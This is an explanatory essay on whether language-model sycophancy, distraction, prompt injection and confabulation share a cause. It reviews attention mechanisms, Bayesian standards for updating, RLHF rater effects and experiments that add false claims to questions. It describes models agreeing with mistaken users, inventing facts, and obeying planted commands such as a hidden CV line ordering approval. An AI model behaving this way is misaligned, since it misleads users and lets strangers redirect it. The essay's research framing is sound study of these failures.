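# Answering the framing instead of the question: do sycophancy, prompt injection, distraction and confabulation share a root?

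## Four failures and the claim that they share a root

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. The result is an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Four of these assistants' failures are well known to researchers. They agree with mistaken users (sycophancy), get easy questions wrong when someone adds unrelated text (distraction), carry out commands that a stranger has planted in a web page (prompt injection), and invent facts about things that do not exist (confabulation, which many papers call "hallucination").

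Researchers have mostly treated the four failures as separate problems, with separate tests and remedies. In each, though, the answer seems to depend too little on the subject of the question and too much on what surrounds it. Several research groups have therefore proposed that some or all of these failures share a cause. If they do, one repair might fix them all, but it might also make the model less useful, because a model needs the surrounding text for most of its useful work.

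### From a stream of text to an answer

A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time, adding each to the sequence before running again. The developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any document or web page that a tool has fetched all go into this one sequence, called the context. Markers label each stretch as, say, a user's message or a tool's output, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker of a passage largely by its style rather than its label.

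Two kinds of layer connect the model's input to its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers as processing information at each token's position, and attention layers as moving information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of many attention heads running in parallel. A head at a given position assigns a weight to every earlier position and copies forward a mixture of the information there, with more from the positions that have more weight. At the end of the sequence, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

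Some answers don't appear in the context. To complete "The capital of Hungary is", a model has to supply "Budapest" from knowledge stored in the numbers set by training. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, supplied such an answer. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and internal features representing Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So at least in this case, the answer depended on the model's internal representation of the question's subject.

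*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines how individual attention heads contribute to such recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. When a sentence asks for the country of the Colosseum, "subject heads" attend to the word "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. "Relation heads" attend to the words "in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever building the sentence names. Mixed heads do some of both, and the MLP layers also favour countries in general. Italy gets the highest total score because all of these components raise it, though most of them could not have singled it out alone. Subject heads also raise the scores of attributes the sentence doesn't ask for, such as "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the sentence asks about a country. Preliminary results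 suggest that relation heads may depend more on the subject in larger models.

A model's stored knowledge can conflict with its context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that first state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Neither source should always take priority. A model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina stored as world champions, and a user who mentions that Spain won the final wants the model to use that news. In the experiments, larger models relied more on stored knowledge. In all 31 models, a fluent paragraph elaborating the false claim made the false answer more likely than a one-line statement did. Changing only the wording of the question shifted some models' reliance on stored knowledge by 80 percentage points or more, and the authors conclude that the balance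 between stored knowledge and context is not a stable property of a model.

Context can make a model choose a wrong answer simply by adding to that answer's score. It can also interfere with recall. According to *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), attention to context in a model's early layers can suppress the later MLP steps that would normally retrieve stored facts about something named in the text.

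### The four failures in one example

Suppose that a model is asked only "Which planet has the shortest day?" and answers "Jupiter". The answer is correct, since Jupiter turns once in about 9.9 hours according to NASA's *Jupiter Facts*. Saturn is a reasonable wrong guess because its day is only slightly longer. NOAA's *Planet Rotations* gives 9 hours 55 minutes for Jupiter and 10 hours 33 minutes for Saturn. The question alone is the clean prompt. Framing is anything that the input adds around the subject, such as a claim, a presupposition, a tone of voice, a neighbouring paragraph or a command. A prompt with added framing is a wrapped prompt.

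| Input | Good answer | Bad answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, and the user's remark that it is surely Saturn | Jupiter | Saturn | Factual sycophancy |
| The question after a long passage on Saturn's rings | Jupiter | Saturn | Distraction |
| The question beside a web page that tells the reader to answer Saturn | Jupiter | Saturn | Prompt injection |
| "How long is a day on Neptune's moon Tavessa?" (there is no such moon) | The model knows of no such moon | "About 16 hours" | Confabulation |

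Factual sycophancy means giving up an answer that the model would otherwise get right because the user asserts or hints at another. The user in the example gives no reason for saying Saturn. If the user had quoted a new measurement of Jupiter's rotation from a named observatory, changing the answer might have been sensible. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use "in-context updating" for any revision of an answer based on information in the context, whether or not it is warranted. They judge a revision by the support available at the time, because good evidence occasionally points to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess is occasionally right. People also use "sycophancy" for overpraising a user's essay or endorsing a user's moral judgments. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that those habits share a mechanism with the factual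 kind, so the claim about a common root covers only factual sycophancy.

A distractor is added text that has no bearing on the correct answer. The passage on Saturn's rings may be accurate, but it has nothing to do with the length of a day. "Irrelevant" is hard to define, however. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Llama See, Llama Do* that if it means "lacking the information needed to answer", then three very different sentences are all irrelevant to the question of which continent Greece is on: "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia", and a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. Under the definition used here, "Greece is in Asia" is not a distractor, because it is a false claim about the subject.

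Niu and colleagues also found a reason why the passage on the rings might do harm even though it contains no claim about days. In the five models they tested, any token that had already appeared in the context became more likely to come next, even if it was a single random word. Its probability could rise ten- to a hundredfold, though it usually started very low. A passage that mentions Saturn in every other sentence would make "Saturn" a more likely answer in the same way. Unrelated text can also help. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", one model favoured "love" and "football", but adding a sentence beforehand about Russian being spoken in Russia shifted it to "Spanish".

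Prompt injection occurs when a model follows a command placed in text it was only meant to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in one of them ordering the system to approve it. The model treats part of the CV as an instruction when all of it should be data. In David C's account, a language model has no built-in boundary between the two and only predicts the next token. A web page that merely states that Saturn has the shortest day contains no injection. A model that believes the page has trusted a bad source, whereas a model that obeys a planted command has misjudged whose instructions to follow. Both errors can produce the same answer, so an experimenter who looks only at the final answer can easily confuse them.

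A model confabulates when it confidently invents an answer that it doesn't know or that doesn't exist. The question about Tavessa wrongly takes for granted that the moon exists (a false presupposition). *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar question, which asks who manufactures a medicine with a made-up name. Models also confabulate about real but obscure subjects, where the question is sound but the model never learned the answer.

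This failure fits the pattern least well. In the Saturn example, the framing has to override a correct answer that the model has stored, but the model has no stored answer about Tavessa to override. It has only the form of the question, which calls for a length of time. The relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found suggest how that could be enough to produce an answer. These components boost typical answers whatever the subject, so they would still promote plausible day lengths for a moon that nobody has ever seen. This is an extrapolation from a small model recalling facts it had learned.

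### Three strengths of the claim

The common-root claim holds that the four failures arise because framing outweighs the queried subject, meaning the thing the question asks about. A simple sum puts this more exactly. For each possible answer, let S be the score it gains from the queried subject and F the score it gains from the framing. The model says "Saturn" instead of "Jupiter" when

F(Saturn) − F(Jupiter) > S(Jupiter) − S(Saturn).

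The user's guess, the passage on the rings and the planted command each increase the left-hand side. If context also suppresses recall, it reduces the right-hand side too. For the invented moon, S is nearly the same for every day length, so a small difference in F determines which one the model gives, unless "I know of no such moon" scores higher than all of them.

S need not come from stored knowledge. In the recruiter's case, the queried subject is the candidate's suitability, and the evidence for it is in the same CV as the hidden command. The numbers needed to solve an arithmetic problem are also in the context, next to any irrelevant ones. A model therefore cannot avoid these failures by relying on stored knowledge over its input.

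Almost any wrong answer satisfies the inequality once someone has decided what to call framing. The claim has three versions, and its strength depends on which one its defenders have in mind.

The weakest is a common description, where one vocabulary fits all the failures, just as "fever" describes both malaria and influenza even though a malaria drug does not treat influenza. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers a formal example covering two of the failures. In its model of sycophancy, an agent fails to tell honesty from agreement, an observable stand-in for it. In its model of hallucination, the agent fails to tell accuracy from fluency or confidence. The mathematics is the same in both models, but this leaves open whether anything in an actual network links the two behaviours.

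A stronger version of the claim is that the four failures have a common cause in training. For instance, text tends to stay on its topic, so a model that learns to predict text may learn to favour whatever its context has already mentioned. This version would be true if that habit produced all four failures, but false if confabulation came from text prediction and sycophancy came from human raters who reward agreement.

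The strongest version of the claim is that the same attention heads, neurons or weights produce the four failures in a given model. This does not follow from a common cause in training, since one kind of training pressure can produce several separate mechanisms. Finding shared parts would not prove much either if the model uses them for every answer. The shared parts have to be specific to the failures, or at least to how the model weighs its context.

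Any of these versions may also hold for only some of the failures. Four failures make six pairs, and showing that sycophancy and distraction go together gives no evidence about whether injection and confabulation do.

### Who has proposed a common root

In 2023, Weston and Sukhbaatar argued in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* that opinions and irrelevant text mislead models through the same attention mechanism. Three later accounts identify different faults. Shapira and colleagues see factual sycophancy as excessive in-context updating, in which a model gives a bare assertion more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Gao and colleagues see over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) see inconsistency across inputs, which they blame on training that grades each answer separately without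 comparing a model's answers to related questions.

These accounts explain different parts of the running example. Excessive updating can occur wherever the context contains a claim, so it should occur even when the user has no stake in Saturn, but it explains little about the Tavessa question, where nobody has claimed anything about the length of the day. Over-compliance easily explains the Tavessa answer, since the user wants a number and the model supplies one. It less easily explains the effect of the passage on Saturn's rings, which contains no request. The inconsistency account covers any case in which a clean and a wrapped prompt should get the same answer but don't, so it doesn't cover a model that gives the same invented day length however the question is phrased.

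### Five predictions

The claim that the four failures share only a description predicts nothing further, so no experiment can refute it. The stronger versions do make predictions, and if the failures share parts, we would expect all five predictions below to hold. A shared cause in training makes the first, second and fourth likely but doesn't strictly require them, and this version could still be true if the third failed.

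1. **One manipulation should affect several failures.** If the answer depends on a balance between subject and framing, then shifting the balance should have effects in more than one place. An experimenter could replace Jupiter with some obscure body that the model knows less about. The model should then defer more to a user's guess, lose its way more often in unrelated text and invent more. Even this manipulation is not dependable: Fouilhé and colleagues found that models held to stored knowledge more firmly for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of their 31 models, and found no such relation in the largest, Qwen3-32B. The result that would count against the claim is a manipulation that strongly changes one failure and leaves the others where they were, in the same model and on comparable questions.

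2. **The failures should vary together across models.** A model that gives in to users more than its peers should also be easier to distract, easier to hijack and readier to invent. Stronger models may do better on every test simply because they are stronger, so the comparison has to allow for general ability. Among models of similar ability, correlations near zero would count against a common root, and negative ones more so. The tests need many different wordings, given how far a rephrased question can move a single model. Training after the initial text-prediction stage complicates the picture further. In Fouilhé and colleagues' data it lowered reliance on stored knowledge by about 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by about 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

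3. **Altering one internal part should change all the failures.** Researchers can switch off a component, a procedure called ablation, and see which behaviours change. Niu and colleagues trace the pull of already-seen words to between 3 and 10 per cent of attention heads, which makes those heads an obvious place to look for effects on sycophancy or injection. An ablation that removes one failure and spares the others would count against common parts, at least for the component in question. An ablation that changes everything is informative only if the model still reads, reasons and recalls facts about as well as before, since a badly damaged model will behave differently on any test.

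4. **A fix for one failure should help with the others.** Developers might train a model to give the same answer with and without a user's opinion, which is one form of consistency training. On the common-root claim that model should also resist the web page and the passage on the rings. A lack of any benefit would count against the claim, and a fix that made another failure worse would count more heavily. The fix must first prove itself on its own ground, however. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises a web page as outside text from one that has merely memorised familiar attacks. A model that has learned to discount the phrase "I think the answer is" has learned about a phrase, and its failure to resist a planted command would show very little.

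5. **Lowering the weight of context should also cost useful context.** If bad framing and good evidence act on the answer by the same route, a model that stops listening to the user who says Saturn should also become slower to accept a sound correction when its own answer is wrong. The contrary result would be a method that reduces the failures while the model goes on accepting well-supported corrections and using the documents it receives as readily as before. Such a method would rule out a single dial for the influence of context. It would leave room for a common cause in training, if training had failed to teach models to tell good evidence from bad and a better procedure could teach it.

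## How much context should count, and why training might get it wrong

To say that a model responds too much to its context, we need a standard for how much it should respond. For simple factual claims, that standard is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

### What a claim is worth

Suppose the question about the shortest day comes with four options (Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune) and somebody names one of them. Let r be the probability that this person picks the right option, and assume that a mistaken person picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the true answer is Saturn, the person says "Saturn" with probability r. If the true answer is Jupiter, the person says "Saturn" with probability (1 − r)/3. The ratio of these probabilities shows how strongly the claim favours Saturn over Jupiter, and Bayes' rule multiplies the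 odds by it:

new odds of Saturn against Jupiter = old odds × 3r/(1 − r)

Suppose that, before the claim is added to its context, the model assigns Jupiter a probability of 0.90 and Saturn 0.05, with the other two planets sharing the rest. The prior odds of Saturn against Jupiter are then 1 to 18.

| How often the source is right (r) | Multiplier | Saturn afterwards | Jupiter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
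| 25% (pure guessing) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| About 86% | 18 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 57 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

A source that is right 60 per cent of the time does much better than chance, but even if it says Saturn, Jupiter should remain much more likely. The two answers become equally likely only when r reaches six-sevenths, or about 0.86. A model that abandons Jupiter because a user thinks the answer is Saturn is behaving as if that user were right more than six times in seven.

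These numbers also fit the inequality between S and F. The difference between two answers' logits is the natural logarithm of their odds, so S(Jupiter) − S(Saturn) is ln 18, or about 2.9. The claim should add ln(3r/(1 − r)) to Saturn's side, which is about 1.5 when r is 0.6 and about 4.0 when r is 0.95. Since 4.0 exceeds 2.9, framing should sometimes outweigh the queried subject. The common-root claim therefore describes an error only if it means that framing gets more weight than it should.

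How far a model should defer also depends on how sure it was. If it had given Jupiter 0.40 and Saturn 0.30, the 60 per cent source should have changed its answer, so frequent changes of mind on hard questions don't prove sycophancy. In the original example, two independent sources who are each right 60 per cent of the time would be just enough to put Saturn ahead, because each multiplies its odds by 4.5. One person saying it twice adds no evidence, although Niu and colleagues found that merely repeating a word makes a model more likely to produce it. A source's word also counts for less when it matches a common mistake. If four in five mistaken people say Saturn because it is the natural wrong guess, the 60 per cent source multiplies the odds by less than 2.

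The calculation assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it rates at 0.90 are right nine times in ten. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI charts reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). But later stages of training can make a model less calibrated.

Nobody knows r in a real conversation, so Shapira, Cheng and Orgad use Bayes' rule to judge whether a revision is warranted, without assuming that models compute anything like it. They leave open how much a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise should count, since that depends on the system's role and the stakes. Models shift further towards a source's view when the source seems more reliable. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports Atwell and colleagues' (2025) finding that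 models shift further towards users' beliefs than rational inference warrants.

When the evidence can't be quantified, a qualitative test may have to suffice. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a response sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the model shifted towards it, and the shift left the response less grounded in evidence, for example by removing a correction the user needed. A model that adopts the user's view because of good new evidence is not sycophantic by this test.

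### Four standards of correct behaviour

Under Bayes' rule, an irrelevant passage should leave every probability unchanged. An article on Saturn's rings is equally likely to exist whichever planet has the shortest day, so the multiplier is 1. But people usually include text for a reason, so a passage can be evidence about what they are asking and might reasonably change how a model reads an ambiguous question.

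The command on the web page, "Answer Saturn", is neither true nor false, so it has no r. Whether the model should follow it depends on whether its writer has the authority to instruct the model. The page's author has no such authority, even if they are an expert in astronomy. The user does, and can tell the model to reply in French without offering evidence that French is correct. Statements of fact on the web page may still count as evidence, though a planted command is a good reason to trust the rest of the page less.

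The calculation fails for the moon Tavessa because it starts by dividing all the probability among possible day lengths, when the right response is to challenge the assumption that there is a day to measure. The question is slight evidence that such a moon exists, so "I know of no such moon" is a better reply than a flat denial.

Questions about real but obscure things need another rule, because the model should sometimes decline to answer them. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, a model whose best guess has probability p of being right can expect to score p − (1 − p)L by giving it. It should therefore answer only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75 per cent when the penalty is 3 points. Inventing the load limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym, so the penalty should vary with the case, as Kalai,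 Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

These differences are a case against a single root. "Framing outweighs the queried subject" suggests that the only problem is giving the framing too much weight, but cutting that weight to zero would be right only for the irrelevant passage. The bare claim deserves some weight, the planted command isn't evidence, and the Tavessa question has no stored fact for the framing to outweigh. On this view, the four failures break four separate rules, and a model could learn any one rule without the others.

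Still, one fault can break several rules. A model might let each passage influence it according to how fluent, prominent or confident the wording is, without properly assessing whether the passage is reliable, relevant or authorised. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad propose roughly this kind of shared process for claims from users and from other sources, but they did not test whether it extends to distractors, commands and presuppositions.

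The reply is testable only if it specifies features of the wording that should mislead a model in every case. For instance, a confident tone should make an unsupported claim, a planted command and a false presupposition all more likely to mislead the model.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Developers commonly refine assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to score responses as those people would, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the assistant may learn to agree.

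In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for that preference in comparisons Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. People also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 per cent.

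The same researchers tested the scoring model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the user's error above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Because a bare correction contains little detail, this figure may partly reflect a tendency to score detailed replies higher. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time.

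Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training could enlarge such a preference. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βR), where R is the response's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Divide the possible responses to a user's false claim into those that agree and those that correct. Their result then amounts to this:

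new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average e^(βR) when agreeing) ÷ (average e^(βR) when correcting)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, except that the multiplier reflects what earns reward and need not track how reliable the user is. Its effect is largest where the model was undecided beforehand. A multiplier of 3 raises the rate of agreement from 50 per cent to 75 per cent, but from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent.

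To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions with a false hint from the user and produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce agreement, which fits what Sharma and colleagues found: choosing the best of many responses with Claude 2's scoring model reduced deference to users' wrong answers, while reinforcement learning made feedback on users' work more biased.

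This can happen even when raters aren't trying to please the user because, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note, a rater may share the user's mistake. A rater who believes that Saturn has the shortest day will mark "Saturn" as the better answer.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far responses in three collections of human comparisons validated the user. In most cases the chosen and rejected responses were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters more often chose the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. The preference was often largest where the user was right. The collections differed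 sharply on false moral or interpersonal claims, with a margin of 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

These results weaken the idea that raters generally want flattery. The training data could still cause sycophancy, because a model whose agreement is rewarded mostly when users are right may learn to agree in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on the human comparisons, but they did test a related method, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater and follows written criteria. One rubric, meant to promote social harmony, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model on each. Models trained with rubrics that stressed the value agreed inappropriately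 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained with rubrics that stressed its opposite. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that careless criteria can cause sycophancy but not how often they do.

The rater account explains sycophancy better than it explains the other three failures. It extends to confabulation if people also reward confidence, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. It explains little about distraction, since raters have no reason to prefer an answer made worse by an irrelevant passage. Training that rewards following instructions might make models more likely to obey planted ones, but a recruiter who saw the candidate's trick would be unlikely to approve of the result.

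Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues points to the same gap. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long run of unrelated maths, science and coding questions lowered agreement by about 1.5 points. Extra context alone did not make the models more agreeable. But the researchers measured only agreement, so the unrelated text could still have done other harm.

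### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confabulation to two stages of training, and neither involves a user to please. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. The researchers show that such a model can also serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid: it accepts statements to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejects the others. If it judges badly, it must also generate errors:

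generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − (number of valid responses ÷ number of wrong ones) − δ

Here δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The fraction on the right of the formula is also tiny, so the bound implies that the model will make mistakes. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even when the text contains no falsehoods and includes examples of people admitting ignorance. A system that answered only what it knew and otherwise declined would avoid these errors, but it would have to decline more often than its training text does.

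Later training could teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage it. When "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, L is 0 in the threshold formula, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the later version of their paper, they report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Developers who choose between models by accuracy would therefore keep o4-mini, although it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined.

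Gao and colleagues trace neurons linked to hallucination back to pretraining, which gives some support to the first half of this argument. But the argument explains only one of the four failures, confabulation. Framing matters there only because a question about a birthday calls for a date, and the error comes from missing knowledge and a poor incentive. The argument applies less directly to Tavessa than to an obscure real moon, although a model trained on tests whose questions nearly all have answers would gain little from checking whether the moon exists. Accuracy scoring should even reduce sycophancy and distraction a little, since it penalises a model for abandoning a right answer, whatever the cause.

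### One stream for instructions and data

A model receives instructions and data in one sequence. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that a standard model also gives a word the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it on entering the network) whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a document. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe also predicts which attacks succeed. The more strongly a model's internal state represents planted text as coming from a trusted speaker, the more likely the attack is to work, and Ye and colleagues could measure this before the model produced any words.

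This account explains prompt injection and partly explains distraction, since nothing in the input marks a passage as irrelevant. But useful evidence arrives in the same stream, so the account explains how framing can affect the answer but not why it would determine the answer. It explains little about sycophancy or confabulation. A model that defers to a user's guess about Saturn may correctly identify who is speaking, and the Tavessa question is a single line from a legitimate user.

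### The habit of going along with a speaker

When a colleague mentions that her sister's flight lands at six, a listener who had never heard of the sister accepts that she has one. Linguists call this accommodation. He and Kaiser's *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World* describes it as a key factor in keeping real conversation smooth. In their model, a listener who hears something unexpected can revise what the two people take for granted, judge the speaker to be less rational, or do both. A language model that only ever revises what is taken for granted will answer a question about Tavessa, an invented moon of Neptune, as if the moon existed.

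Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky use this idea in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026) to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Epistemic vigilance is a listener's readiness to check whether a speaker is well informed and honest before believing them. People need both accommodation and vigilance, since a listener who questioned every assumption would be impossible to talk to. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise describe factual sycophancy as a lapse in vigilance.

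This explanation covers more of the failures than the other three. It covers false presuppositions directly, and it covers sycophancy without assuming that the model wants approval. It might also cover distraction, because listeners expect whatever a speaker adds to be relevant, and a model with the same expectation would try to use the passage on Saturn's rings. It covers injection only in combination with the single stream, since the page's author is not in conversation with the model. It does not cover invented answers about obscure real subjects, because those questions contain nothing false to accept.

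Li and colleagues count building on a flawed premise as one form of sycophancy. Under their definition, a model that describes Tavessa's day is already being sycophantic, so a study that used the definition would find sycophancy and acceptance of false presuppositions together whether or not they had a common cause.

It is also unclear where a model would acquire the habit. It could learn it from pretraining text, which is full of people accommodating one another, or from raters who do the same and may reward it. If the habit comes from the raters, this account may just be another description of their influence. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests an earlier origin. But by then the model had been fine-tuned on example responses, which could also have taught it to go along with the user.

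## Experiments that add a false claim to a question

If models agree with users to please them, a false claim should influence the models much less when someone else makes it, or when the user will never see the answer. If models give too much weight to whatever anyone asserts, these changes should matter much less. In their paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues tried both changes on four commercial models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5).

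### Changing who makes the claim

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The researchers kept the ones that a model got right unaided, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They used the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible. If the question were which planet has the shortest day, they would probably have used Saturn rather than Neptune. Some versions presented the claim as the user's own ("I believe the answer is..."). Others credited it to a friend or stranger with no credentials, a professor, a textbook, or several independent sources. In one version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

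Every kind of source overturned some correct answers. The user had more influence than a person without credentials, but far less than experts, reference works and tools. It seems to have mattered little whether a tool really returned the answer, since most models followed it nearly as often when the user merely said that a lookup tool had given it. Models also followed an anonymous source more often when the prompt described it as right 90 per cent of the time than when the figure was 50 or 20 per cent.

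The same patterns appeared when the model answered first and received the claim in a second message. But the correlation between the two formats across questions was only 0.49, so a claim that works in one format often fails in the other.

Trusting a textbook or a lookup tool is usually sensible, so these results don't by themselves show that models give claims too much weight. The better evidence is how little a user's bare opinion loses by having nothing behind it. For two small open models, the paper's appendix reports how far each claim moved the log-odds of the answer it concerned:

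| Claim added to the question | Llama-3.1-8B, user | Llama-3.1-8B, reliable source | Qwen2.5-7B, user | Qwen2.5-7B, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a wrong answer (model was right) | 5.6 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 25.0 |
| Doubts the right answer (model was right) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| Asserts the right answer (model was wrong) | 5.9 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 24.9 |

In Llama, a user's "I believe the answer is..." had 86 per cent as much effect as a source described as reliable when both backed a wrong answer. In Qwen, it had about two-thirds as much. The user's statement raised Llama's log-odds for the wrong answer by 5.6, which multiplies the odds by roughly 270. On a four-option question, Bayes' rule would justify that only if the user were right about 99 times in 100. Llama also gave the reliable sources too much weight, multiplying the odds by about 660, when a source that is right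 nine times in ten would justify only 27. Models trained as assistants tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, which inflates both multipliers, so the comparison between user and source is more trustworthy than either number.

### Setting the user against a source, and hiding the answer

A sycophantic model should side with the user in a disagreement. To test this, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user backs one wrong answer and another source, such as a professor, backs a different one. They also swapped the two answers and varied the order of the statements. When models abandoned their own answer for one of the wrong ones, they chose the other source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

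The audience experiment separated the user's role as a source of claims from their role as a reader. The researchers told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both versions, they told the model that its score would depend only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers towards it by about the same amount in both.

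Models that ignored the instructions about the audience would have produced the same result, so the researchers checked for this in two ways. They asked the models who would receive the answer and what would determine the score. They also added a second task to the prompt, a choice between two words. RELAY earned points only if the user received the reply, while SAFE earned a fixed number whoever received it. When RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, RELAY was the better choice only if the user received the reply. In other versions SAFE always earned more, which would reveal a model that chose RELAY whenever the user was the recipient.

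This is good evidence against calculated flattery, where a model knows the better answer and tells the user something else. It is weaker evidence against the idea that human raters taught models to agree, because a habit of agreeing learned in training could operate even when there is no one to please. Telling the model in both versions that approval wouldn't count may also have suppressed any flattery that normally occurs.

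### What a model does before anyone trains it to please

Base models are trained only to predict text, without human ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models with the assistants developers made from them. They used 13 saved versions from five model lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Their method measures the two sides of the inequality between S and F separately. A model's lead is the gap in log-probability between its own answer and the claimed one before the claim appears. The push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

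More reliable sources already had more influence on base models. A professor's claim moved them further than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers picked ten such comparisons and checked them in each lineage on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same sentence had the stronger effect on both the assistant and its base model. Later training mostly changed the size of the effects. It raised the influence of professors and users in three of the lineages and left it roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama-3.1.

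One test sentence, "One of the listed options is B," named an option without saying it was correct. Its effect was at least half as large as that of a professor's endorsement, and at most equal to it. Even the unreliable stranger's endorsement moved models towards the named option, never away from it. So in these small models, much of what looks like deference comes from the option being named in the prompt. Niu and colleagues found a similar effect with repeated words, and this may be one cause that sycophancy and distraction share.

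### What remains specific to the user

Several findings don't fit an account based only on the weight of claims. In Yao and colleagues' main comparison, the user's "I insist the answer is X" moved models the most, more than a professor's plain statement. Insistence helped only in the first person, and a professor who "insisted" the answer was X moved models less than one who "said" it. Base models also showed this pattern, so it probably reflects how people write rather than what raters reward.

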